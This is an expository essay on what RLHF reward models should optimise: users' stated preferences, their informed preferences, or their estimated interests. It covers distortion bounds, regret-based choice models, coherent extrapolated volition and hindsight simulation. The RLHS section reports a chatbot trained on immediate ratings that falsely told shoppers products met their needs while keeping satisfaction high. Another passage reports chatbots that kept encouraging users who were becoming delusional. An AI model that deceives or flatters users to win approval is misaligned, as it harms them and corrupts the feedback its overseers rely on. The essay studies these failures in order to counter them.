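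Random variation in people's choices can reveal something about the strength of their preferences, which a vote omits. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose more consistently when more is at stake for them. Under this model, a user who gains 1 from A picks it 73% of the time, and a user who loses 5 picks it 0.7% of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that fitting the model to one user's repeated choices recovers that user's utilities, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. A developer would have to ask each user the same question many times and get an independent answer each time, but real people remember their last answer, and some click carelessly for reasons unrelated to the stakes. A careless user with a strong preference can leave the same record as a careful user with a mild one.

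Developers rarely ask anyone the same question many times. They pool single answers from many people, which loses most of the information about how strongly each person prefers an option. The table shows the expected share of choices for A when all three users, including the two who gain 1, choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Third user's loss from A | Total benefit of A | Share of pooled choices for A |
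|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 57.7% |
| 3 | −1 | 50.3% |
| 5 | −3 | 49.0% |
| 50 | −48 | 48.7% |

With a loss of 3, A still wins although it does more harm than good. With a loss of 5, A narrowly loses. Making the loss ten times as large hardly changes the result, because the third user already rejects A almost every time.

This is a limit of the data that a larger sample does not remove. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that two populations can produce identical pooled choices and still differ in which reply benefits them more on average. With one comparison per person, a population in which nobody cares looks the same as one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns a single score from such comparisons can always rank replies by their average benefit.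 They also find that the learned ranking normally matches the ranking by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent from reply to reply and follow the same distribution for every reply. The Pell Grant case violates this condition because opinions vary much more about the grant than about other topics.

### Pooled choices and the Borda count

When raters disagree, RLHF works like an election. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of beating the others. This holds if the model can give each reply any score and developers choose the pairs uniformly at random.

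At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each reply equals the reply's actual average win rate. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so a reply with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

The Borda winner can lose a direct vote. Suppose developers add reply C, a clumsier version of the warning in B, to the comparisons for Mara's question. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the replies A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 votes to 40 and beats C by the same margin, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although A would have won without C. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies a particular danger for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

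Raters who understand the rule can exploit it by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 supporters of A pretended to prefer C to B, the average for B would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to do this, which weakens the argument that preferences are easy to observe.

Another advantage of the Borda count, Halpern and colleagues note, is that it favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that divide them, although critics complain that this rewards blandness. The Borda count also gives less weight to extreme likes and dislikes than an average of benefits would. That hurts the students who need the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

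Some researchers propose that the reward model should predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score, so that developers can see where raters' standards conflict. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the pairs of replies by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all of the data preferred the harmful reply for 25% of prompts designed to trick assistants. A model that predicted ranges did so for 13% when the researchers scored each reply by the low end of its range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

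Developers could also collect more informative answers. Halpern and colleagues review work showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out which types of people a population contains and how common each type is. The time a rater takes to answer may also indicate how strong the preference is. Both remedies improve the measurement of stated preferences while keeping them as the target, so a defender of stated preferences can welcome them.

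### How much average benefit is lost

Gölz and colleagues use a ratio called distortion to measure how much benefit users lose when feedback leaves out how strong their preferences are. Distortion is the highest average benefit any assistant could give users, divided by the average benefit the trained assistant gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means users get half of what was possible. They look for the worst case over all possible populations of users.

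They assume that each user's benefit from a reply lies between 0 and 1, that everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, and that developers have unlimited data about a single prompt. A number k describes how consistently people choose. With k at 1 the formula is the usual one, and with k at 5 someone for whom one reply is worth 1 and the other 0 picks the better reply 99.3% of the time. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible replies, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

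(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This comes to 1.08 when k is 1, 2.53 when k is 5, and about 5 when k is 10. More consistent choices weaken the guarantee, because a person who always picks the better reply reveals nothing about how much better it is.

To prove the limit, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who benefit greatly from one special reply and not at all from the others. Everyone else benefits slightly from each of the other replies and not at all from the special one. The researchers size the two groups so that every comparison splits 50–50. The votes therefore don't distinguish the special reply from the others, even though its average benefit is 2.53 times that of any other reply when k is 5.

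Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. It trains an assistant that no rival within the same limit on drift from the starting model would beat in more than half of all comparisons. RLHF does worse. Without a limit on drift, its worst-case distortion is at least about k when k is large, and at most the square of the formula above, which is 6.4 when k is 5. With a limit on drift, its worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with k.

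The exponential case involves three replies, X, Y and Z. Most users love Z, get a little from X and get nothing from Y, while a tiny minority love only Y. Nearly all the comparisons are between Z and either X or Y. X and Y usually lose, but the minority's votes give Y a slightly better record than X, so Y gets a higher score. If the starting model almost never writes Z, and the limit on how far training can move the model prevents it from learning to, the assistant is effectively limited to X and Y. RLHF then makes it write Y nearly every time, although only the tiny minority benefits.

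In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this failure to a mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model's output. In the example, Z is common in the comparisons and rare in the output. The researchers analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores, and find that in a representative range of penalty strengths the worst-case distortion grows roughly in proportion to k × B. Here B is a limit on the mismatch, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the starting model's output. When the two frequencies match, distortion grows only in proportion to k, as it does for the best possible method. Gölz and colleagues had left this matching case open.

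The two results are compatible, and the dispute is mainly about which case is typical. A developer who collects comparisons of the starting model's own replies will be close to the favourable case, while one who reuses comparisons of another model's replies may not be. But the "decent" in the paper's subtitle is relative to other methods that learn from comparisons. In the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the researchers conclude that RLHF without a mismatch can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. The published bound guarantees less than that when people choose consistently. With k at 5, even Nash learning may deliver only about 40% of the achievable benefit in the worst case.

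Actual losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured benefit with ratings they had held back. Under Nash learning, which served everyone from the same mix of coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that accounted for each person's group membership reduced this to 1.08. Chat assistants often have information about their users from settings and earlier conversations, so they could tailor replies similarly. This would help the students in the Pell Grant case if the assistant had information about their family income. However, a small loss in choosing a coffee does not imply a small loss in a decision with much higher stakes, such as whether to resign.

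### What people judge when they compare

The distortion results assume that people choose between options according to the Bradley-Terry formula, based on what each option is worth to them. For tasks with several steps, researchers have usually taken an option's worth to be the sum of the rewards along the way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge something else. Their example compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards, since nothing bad has happened so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

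Knox and colleagues propose that people compare options by regret, which measures how far a course of action falls short of the best available one. When actions have predictable results, the formula is:

regret = value of the starting position − (rewards collected + value of the final position)

The value of a position is the total reward still available to someone who acts perfectly from there. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its goal. If it takes two steps towards the goal, it loses 2 points and ends up three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps in the wrong direction, it also loses 2 points but ends up seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A model based on summed rewards predicts that people will choose each path half of the time, while a model based on regret predicts that they will choose the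 path towards the goal 98% of the time.

To test the idea, the researchers recruited people online to compare short stretches of a delivery task on a grid with coins, roadblocks and sheep to avoid. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, and reward functions learned with the regret model produced behaviour that served the task better. The choice of model can matter a great deal, because changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step leaves every comparison of equally long paths unchanged under the summed-reward model. But a robot that earns a point for every step can get more reward by never reaching its destination.

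The experiment used a grid rather than a conversation, where developers usually treat a whole reply as one step. If people judge advice in the same way, their ratings already reflect where they expect it to lead, which strengthens the case for stated preferences. A rater who picks reply B may be thinking less about how the warning feels to read than about the position it leaves Mara in. The regret model also separates good decisions from good outcomes when luck plays a part. Mara's business might survive even if leaving her job was a bad decision. But Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely where people lack expertise.

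## The case for optimising informed preferences

A developer who optimises informed preferences rewards the replies that people would choose if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Which reply is better still depends on Mara's own aims, as it does for a defender of stated preferences. But if she picks reply A only because she overestimates how long her savings will last, the developer corrects for that mistake.

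The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A follows his request without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Mara's case may be similar. She wants a business that survives, and she chooses A because she thinks hers will. A developer who knows how quickly such businesses use up savings can favour B without taking a view on whether running a business is a good way to live.

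### From better information to a better self

Versions of this position differ in how much they change the person whose preferences count. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, traces the idea to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In 1874 he considered the view that a person's future good is what he would now desire if he could foresee the consequences of every option. Harsanyi required more than foresight, adding careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. The state of mind matters for the gambler who asks at night how to win back his losses, since he may know the odds perfectly well.

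In a 1979 book, the philosopher Richard Brandt appealed to the desires a person would have if fully informed. He counted desires as rational if they would survive vivid and repeated exposure to the relevant facts. The problem is that fully informed people no longer need information. Someone who wants to see a film benefits from looking up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person already knows and has no wish to look. Likewise, a fully informed Mara would have no use for the warning in reply B.

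Railton avoided this by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his view, a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully and vividly informed about their situation and made no errors in reasoning. For RLHF, this means a developer should ask informed raters which reply they would want the uninformed Mara to receive, rather than which reply they would prefer to read themselves.

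Yudkowsky's proposal changes the person most. He proposed that a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity should follow what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Someone who thought faster might drop an elaborate plan for reaching a banana in favour of a simple one. Becoming the people we wish we were would also change our motives. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants. The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a later version, in which simulated delegates for each person negotiate and vote on what the AI does.

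Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The person would readily agree with a nearby wish after an explanation, but would find a distant one incomprehensible. He would give distant wishes more power to prevent things than to bring them about. He also warns people helping a friend not to extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering. It is a short extrapolation to say that Mara would want to know about her savings, and a much longer one to say that a wiser Mara would give up her ambitions.

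### Giving raters more to go on

Developers cannot question a fully informed Mara, but they can give real raters more time, more expertise or more knowledge of what happened.

Giving people time to deliberate corrects for haste and mood. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, even for delivery at the same hour. Similarly, Mara might rate encouragement more highly after a bad Monday at work, which a developer could detect by asking her again on Sunday. Interviewers can also point out where a person's answers conflict and invite them to reconsider. But deliberation supplies no new facts, so raters who think about Mara's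 plan for an hour still don't know how much she has saved.

An expert can supply information that raters lack. Before raters compare the replies, an accountant could tell them how long similar businesses take to make a profit. However, the accountant's own values, such as a preference for security, may influence which figures they present. A developer could reduce this influence by consulting two experts who disagree and leaving the final comparison to the rater.

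A rater who knows the consequences does not have to forecast them. But it could take years to see how Mara's business fares, and by then she may have acted on bad advice.

### Hindsight simulation

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the consequences instead. A language model simulates what a user decides after talking to the assistant and how the decision turns out. The rater learns this outcome before judging the conversation.

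A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict its outcome, and the advice itself influences that prediction. Training on immediate ratings therefore favours replies that raise people's expectations, whether or not the facts support them. The method addresses this by having a separate simulation supply the outcome, so the assistant gains nothing by making the rater too optimistic. Exaggeration in the reply cannot make the simulated product any better, although the simulation may still be inaccurate.

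Liang and colleagues show mathematically that looking further ahead brings the rater's judgement closer to the full benefit. Suppose each month brings Mara a benefit between 0 and 1, and each month counts for a fraction γ of the month before. If the simulation stops after N further months, the difference in benefit between two replies that it can miss is at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, the total possible benefit is 10. A judgement made with no hindsight can miss up to 9 of this, one made after 12 months up to 2.5, and one made after 36 months up to 0.2. A short simulation would therefore be enough to judge a purchase that disappoints on the first day, but not a business that takes two years to fail.

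The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise customers of an online shop, people looking for a restaurant, and students choosing a course. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and compared the conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. In the shop, a customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which of three products met it.

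A purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1 for true utility, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scored 1 and the more expensive one scored 0.77.

When Llama-2-7B learned from immediate ratings, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average true utility was −0.71. The chatbot claimed, for example, that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. When it learned from ratings made with hindsight about whether the purchase met the requirement, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. Utility was 0.12 when the researchers simulated the outcomes with the assistant's own model, which was smaller and less accurate.

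They then tested both kinds of training on 200 people in the United States, using Llama-3-8B and ten shopping scenarios, with ten people using each version of the chatbot in each scenario. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

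| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost equal, so a thumbs-up button would hardly have shown which one misled people and which one helped them. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a participant's first rating and true utility.

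These results are strong evidence that hindsight can correct false beliefs about products. They are weaker evidence about what people care about, because the researchers assigned the requirements. The method also failed in one case where a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended one for $950 without mentioning another for $770 that also had them. Customers learned only about the product they bought, so they had no reason to mark the chatbot down for not mentioning the cheaper one. The researchers tested a fuller form of hindsight that also covers the other options.

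### Mara rates the replies again

Suppose Mara follows reply A, leaves her job, and runs out of savings after 14 months. If she compares the replies again, she will probably choose B. If her business had survived, she might have chosen A, even though the risk when she asked was the same. A single outcome therefore depends on luck as well as the quality of the advice.

A developer can reduce the effect of luck by simulating many futures. Suppose the business fails in 70 futures out of 100, and Mara always picks the reply that led to the better outcome. B then wins 70 of the 100 comparisons, so a reward model scores it higher. But if a failure leaves her 5 units worse off than staying in her job, and a success leaves her 20 units better off, leaving is better by 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5 units on average. Comparisons in hindsight, like immediate ones, don't record how strong her preferences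 are, so the developer would also have to ask Mara how good or bad each outcome was.

The simulation's accuracy matters more for Mara than in the shop example. A product list shows whether a television has 8K resolution, but nobody has a similar list of facts about Mara's future. If the simulator is too pessimistic about small businesses, training will teach the assistant to discourage people like her. The assistant would have no incentive to deceive her, but its advice would still be wrong.

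### Can one person compare two lives?

Even with a perfect simulation, Mara would still have to compare two lives. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that defining well-being by fully informed preferences is unworkable. He thinks people can properly judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. To avoid this, an adviser might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But someone who suddenly remembers dozens of lives may see them very differently from the people who lived them. Informed versions of Mara at 30 and at 60 might also give conflicting advice.

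The philosopher Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity. Each life takes a certain kind of person to appreciate it. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no stable personality from which to prefer one. Rosati also doubts that people have to care what such an adviser wants. If someone hates chocolate, an imaginary self's obsession with it gives them no reason to order it. This is a version of the engagement requirement, the idea that what is good for a person must be able to appeal to them. Sarch (2011) rejects the requirement, while Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting people's ideals for themselves among their existing motivations.

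Norlin replies that these arguments work only against views that require full information. A developer who asks what Mara would prefer with the information she can absorb doesn't need an adviser who has lived every possible life. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* adds that an imperfect method for finding out what is good for someone can still be useful. It proposes a parliament of simulated selves, each with a different history, who vote and bargain. No member would have lived every life, so the parliament could still misjudge some lives. That would rule it out as a definition of well-being, but a reward proxy only has to be better than the alternatives. Where the informed versions of Mara split evenly, a developer could give both replies the same score.

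It remains unclear what to do when information changes a person's values. Two years of running a business might teach Mara to enjoy risk and lose interest in the friends she now sees every evening. Should her later self decide whether she was right to leave? Yudkowsky, in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, observes that taking heroin would make him enthusiastic about it, but that this is no reason to give it to him. He would judge possible futures by his present values. A developer who followed him would accept what Mara has learned about her savings but might discount her new taste for risk. To do that, the developer has to separate corrected mistakes from changed preferences.

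### Telling preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not allow this separation. They treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things, a reward function that represents what a person wants and a "planner" that turns wants into actions:

behaviour = planner(reward function)

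The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. Many combinations produce exactly the same behaviour, and some of them are absurd:

- Mara wants whatever she does at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- Mara wants nothing, and simply acts as she does.
- Mara wants the opposite of everything she seems to want, and always fails to get it.

More observation does not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what Mara would do in every situation, including what she would say when giving ratings or expressing regret. Without further assumptions, whatever an AI system does for her could fall short of what she wants by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

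Scientists usually handle such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any program that contains Mara's planner and reward function can compute her behaviour with a few extra lines. A few more lines turn that behaviour into one of the absurd explanations, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she does. The absurd explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest one possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little code, so we cannot use simplicity to determine even whether Mara wants her business to survive or to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of her biases would probably need a longer program, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her in each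 situation.

They add that their result is "no reason for despair". People routinely judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and a developer can build in similar ones. One is that when Mara says "I wish I had known", she is reporting a mistake rather than a new taste.

The assumptions chosen can change which reply wins. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by three economists for choosing a medical treatment on behalf of an unconscious patient. The physician uses the patient's earlier survey answers to estimate how strongly the patient overweights losses and distorts probabilities, then calculates what the patient would choose without these tendencies. The calculation treats extra weight on losses as an error. If Mara prefers B mainly because she dreads losing her savings, the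 same correction might favour A. Someone who regards her dread as a reasonable preference would object, and her behaviour cannot show who is right. Defenders of stated preferences face a similar problem, since the Bradley-Terry formula also assumes a particular kind of error.

### Is there a rational chooser inside?

Infante and colleagues doubt that a correct answer always exists. They call the attempt to remove errors from people's choices "preference purification", and argue that it depends on imagining a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In one experiment, the median value of a coffee mug was $7.12 among students who had just received one and $3.12 among students choosing between a mug and money. It is hard to justify both values, but the difference between them does not show whether the higher one is too high or the lower one too low.

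Their main example is Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They ask what Joe would do with unlimited intelligence, information, memory and self-control. He would know exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, yet he might find no fact or rule of reasoning that determines how to weigh health against pleasure. If he then took whichever item was in front, he would not be making a mistake. If rationality required a fixed ranking, he would have to invent one, and it would hardly be a preference that the ordinary Joe had all along.

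Mara's choice between security and independence may be like this. Even with every relevant fact, she might lean towards whichever reply she reads first. If so, she has no stable informed preference, and a developer who reported one would be making it up.

This criticism is weaker when people are wrong about facts. Infante and colleagues accept that customers who pay more than necessary for identical electricity are making a mistake, and Mara's false belief about her savings is the same kind of mistake. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification more generally. On its account, rationality can concern whether a person's attitudes fit together, a standard one can apply without supposing that anyone has a rational agent inside them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'*, part of a later exchange with Hausman, that he does not fully endorse the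 approach they criticise.

The economists Bernheim and Rangel suggest a more modest procedure, which relies only on preferences that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change. In RLHF, a developer would vary the order of the replies and the time of day, and train only on comparisons where the rater's choice is consistent. This would give no guidance where Mara's answers keep changing, but the developer would not have to invent a preference for her.

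### When the preference stops being the user's

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that preferences determine what is good would correct them. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of Sobel's argument, includes Enoch's comparison with a watch. People check the battery because the watch is supposed to track the time. If its reading determined the time, a low battery wouldn't matter. Correcting preferences likewise makes sense if they track a good that exists independently of them, but then they are only evidence of a person's interests.

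A desire theorist can answer with a case from *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009), in which a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. She arguably wants the marriage she imagines, and information shows her that she can't have it. The correction matters because of her own aim, just as it matters to Fred because of his wish for a diamond. This answer justifies correcting someone's beliefs but not replacing their aims, unless they already want to be rid of those aims, as Fred does with his hatred.

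How far an informed preference is Mara's own therefore depends on how the developer obtains it. If she learns how long similar businesses take to make a profit and then rates the replies again, the new rating is plainly hers. If a language model predicts that rating, the prediction is still about her preference, and the developer can check it by giving her the facts. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that even an ideal adviser's wishes for a person must stay within what the adviser could reliably convey to that person. A simulated Mara would not meet this condition if the real Mara could never follow her reasons.

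The simulated customers in the experiments by Liang and colleagues were further from real users, because a language model played them, following requirements the researchers had written. In a separate check, the model's preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios. This supports using the model to predict what people in general would say about a purchase, but it doesn't show that the model can predict what Mara would say about her life.

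Mara's disagreement is the clearest test of whether a developer is following her preference. For Yudkowsky, if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". A developer who agrees treats the simulation as a forecast of Mara's choice, and changes the reward if she hears the facts and still chooses A. A developer who keeps rewarding B because a better-informed Mara would supposedly choose it is no longer following her preference, and has to defend the reward as an estimate of her interests.

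## The case for optimising estimated interests

A developer who optimises estimated interests rewards the reply that will probably leave Mara better off, even if she still prefers the other one after hearing all the facts. The developer treats her preferences as useful but not decisive evidence of what is good for her.

Defenders of this policy often start with what people expect from human advisers. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a good parent does not hand over candy on every request, a trained therapist does not accept every story a client tells, and a caring mentor does not praise every idea. People trust such advisers because they will say unwelcome things. If an adviser always agreed with Mara, she would know the answer before asking and learn nothing from it. The comparison with a parent is weak, since nobody has a parent's authority over Mara.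 But she might well choose a blunt mentor, and she could stop listening if the advice proved useless.

Another argument starts from Gabriel's point that well-informed people can still want what harms them. A patient with anorexia may know the medical risks and still want a plan for losing more weight. A reward based on informed preferences might favour a reply that supplies it. A defender of informed preferences could answer that the illness distorts the patient's reasoning. But if the patient has the facts right and the plan would achieve her goal, the defender is objecting to the goal itself, which requires some view of what is good for her.

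A view of what is good for people may be easier to agree on than it seems. Philosophers disagree deeply about which goals are rational, but Gabriel calls their disagreement about well-being "relatively narrow". Most people accept that health, security, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth are part of a good life. Gabriel adds that economists who study human development measure what people can do and be, and that these measures have gained some acceptance across cultures. A developer can therefore see that the patient needs food without first choosing between hedonism and an objective-list theory of well-being.

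Gabriel concludes that AI systems should not act against human interests, and he treats this requirement, along with safety, as a rough limit on acceptable AI. That limit rules out the weight-loss plan. Optimising interests is more demanding, because the developer also has to decide which of two harmless replies does a person more good.

### Long-term well-being in personal advice

Anderson and colleagues would keep immediate preferences as the objective for coding, summarising, retrieving information and many other productivity tasks. If Mara asks for a spreadsheet formula, she can see straight away whether it works. But advice about her life can affect her beliefs, decisions and reliance on the assistant long after the conversation ends. Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode that optimises long-term well-being in such cases.

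Anderson and colleagues define well-being as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over a longer period. They leave open which philosophical theory of well-being is right. An athlete may be in pain while setting a personal record and be better off for it. Someone who enjoys an evening of snacks and social media may know that it is doing them no good. The outcomes they value include less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs.

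One of their examples shows why ratings of single replies can miss these outcomes. A user keeps asking about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest, and each time the assistant says that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply may be reasonable, but over several weeks the reassurance can keep the user from facing the truth. A rater who compares two replies from one evening never sees this. Even if the user later regrets the lost weeks, the developer can't easily tell which of 40 replies to penalise. Training therefore tends to follow immediate signals, such as approval.

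Anderson and colleagues also blame the role that assistants learn to play. An assistant that has learned to comply acts like a concierge, even when the user needs a coach. They cite news reports of people who became delusional while talking to a chatbot. Some of these users mentioned lost sleep or rising stress, and the chatbot kept collaborating enthusiastically. The reports show that this failure happens, but not how common it is.

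A sceptic might prefer to change the product rather than the training, for instance by adding a coach setting or a reminder to take a break. Anderson and colleagues reply that such features would keep conflicting with a model that had learned to seek approval. This prediction is plausible, but their paper makes a case for research and does not test it by comparing a retrained assistant with one that has only new features.

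### From avoiding harm to supporting flourishing

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue more broadly in *Positive Alignment* that AI should promote people's wellbeing as well as avoid harm. They compare AI safety with psychology, which for most of the twentieth century concentrated on mental illness and only later studied what makes lives go well. Similarly, a doctor who only prevented disease would neglect the part of the job that involves promoting health. An assistant can refuse every dangerous request and still flatter its users or give them quick answers that teach them nothing.

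They suggest that training assistants to support flourishing could also prevent problems such as sycophancy, which developers now tackle one at a time. An assistant that has learned to help Mara understand her options would presumably flatter her less. Their evidence is an analogy with psychologists' finding that building people's strengths can reduce psychiatric symptoms. The analogy makes the idea worth testing, but language models may not respond to training as people respond to therapy.

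Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose one theory of well-being. They supplement the three main families with perfectionism, the view that people flourish by developing virtues and other human capacities. They expect the different goods to support one another. For example, courage might help Mara build something worthwhile, which could bring her satisfaction and pleasure. They also warn against maximising a single measure such as happiness or productivity, because a good life may include struggle and moral conflict.

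They think the assistant should act like a lawyer or doctor, whose client relies on expert judgement but makes the final choice. They call this "scaffolded autonomy". Users and communities would decide which goals the system pursues, and some might choose a system that simply follows instructions.

This makes their position closer to preference-based ones than it first appears. If Mara asks an assistant to hold her to her long-term plans, then an assistant that resists her impulses is putting one of her preferences ahead of another. The difference between the positions matters most for people who have never told the assistant what they want from it in the long run. The developer still has to choose how to train the assistant to treat these people, and Laukkonen and colleagues would train it to support their flourishing.

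### When people's claims compete

Another argument for interests concerns people who compete for help. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, distinguishes subjective standards for comparing people's claims, which depend only on their preferences, from objective standards. He argues that subjective standards give strongly counterintuitive results about which claims are urgent. For example, a man may be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but it does not follow that other people have as much reason to help him build it as to help him get enough to eat.

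Suppose an assistant assigns a charity's volunteers and has one volunteer free for an afternoon. A man wants help with his monument, and the strength of his preference is 10. A woman wants someone to bring her food, and the strength of hers is 7. An assistant that maximises the satisfaction of preferences sends the volunteer to the man, but most people would send the volunteer to the woman. Measuring the preferences better would not change the assistant's choice, because the numbers are already accurate. In the Pell Grant case, by contrast, part of the problem was that votes did not record how much the poorer students had at stake.

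A developer who trains on a single reward for everyone also has to weigh users' competing claims. If a warning about debt is a minor inconvenience to thousands of users but saves a few from losing their homes, Scanlon's argument gives the developer a reason to favour the warning, however intensely the others dislike reading it.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued similarly in 1986 that anyone has a reason to want a stranger's headache to stop. But he thought hardly anyone has a reason to care whether the stranger climbs Kilimanjaro, even if the stranger wants this far more than relief from the headache.

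Defenders of preferences can reply that ignoring the monument means ignoring what matters most to the man. They can also attribute the intuition that food is more urgent to side effects. Hunger frustrates almost every other desire a person has, and if strong wishes created strong claims, people would gain by cultivating expensive wishes. These effects explain many real cases, but not the case where the monument still matters more to the man after he has taken all the effects of hunger into account. Scanlon admits that the reasons for using objective standards "seem inconclusive and possibly circular". The reasoning would be circular, for example, if it held that food is urgent because people owe each other help in getting it, and that they owe this help because food is urgent.

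Scanlon later argued in *The Status of Well-Being* (1996) that the standards people use to compare claims reflect what they owe one another, and leave out much of what makes a life go well. The philosopher John Rawls, for instance, proposed comparing people's income, liberties and social bases of self-respect. Two people could be equal in all of these while one was much happier and more successful than the other. The monument case therefore supports using a standard of basic interests to share out help, but gives much less support to using it to advise Mara on how to live, where she is not competing with anyone.

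### What a fiduciary would do

Fiduciary law is a long-established model for serving another person's interests. It requires fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, to act with loyalty and care towards their clients. Benthall and Shekman (2023) give two justifications for these duties in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*. First, clients are vulnerable because they entrust their bodies, money or secrets to someone who knows more than they do. Second, no contract can specify everything the expert should do, so the duties fill the gaps with what both sides would have agreed to if they could have negotiated every detail. Mara is in a similar position, since she can't inspect how the developer trained her assistant and doesn't know which risks to ask about.

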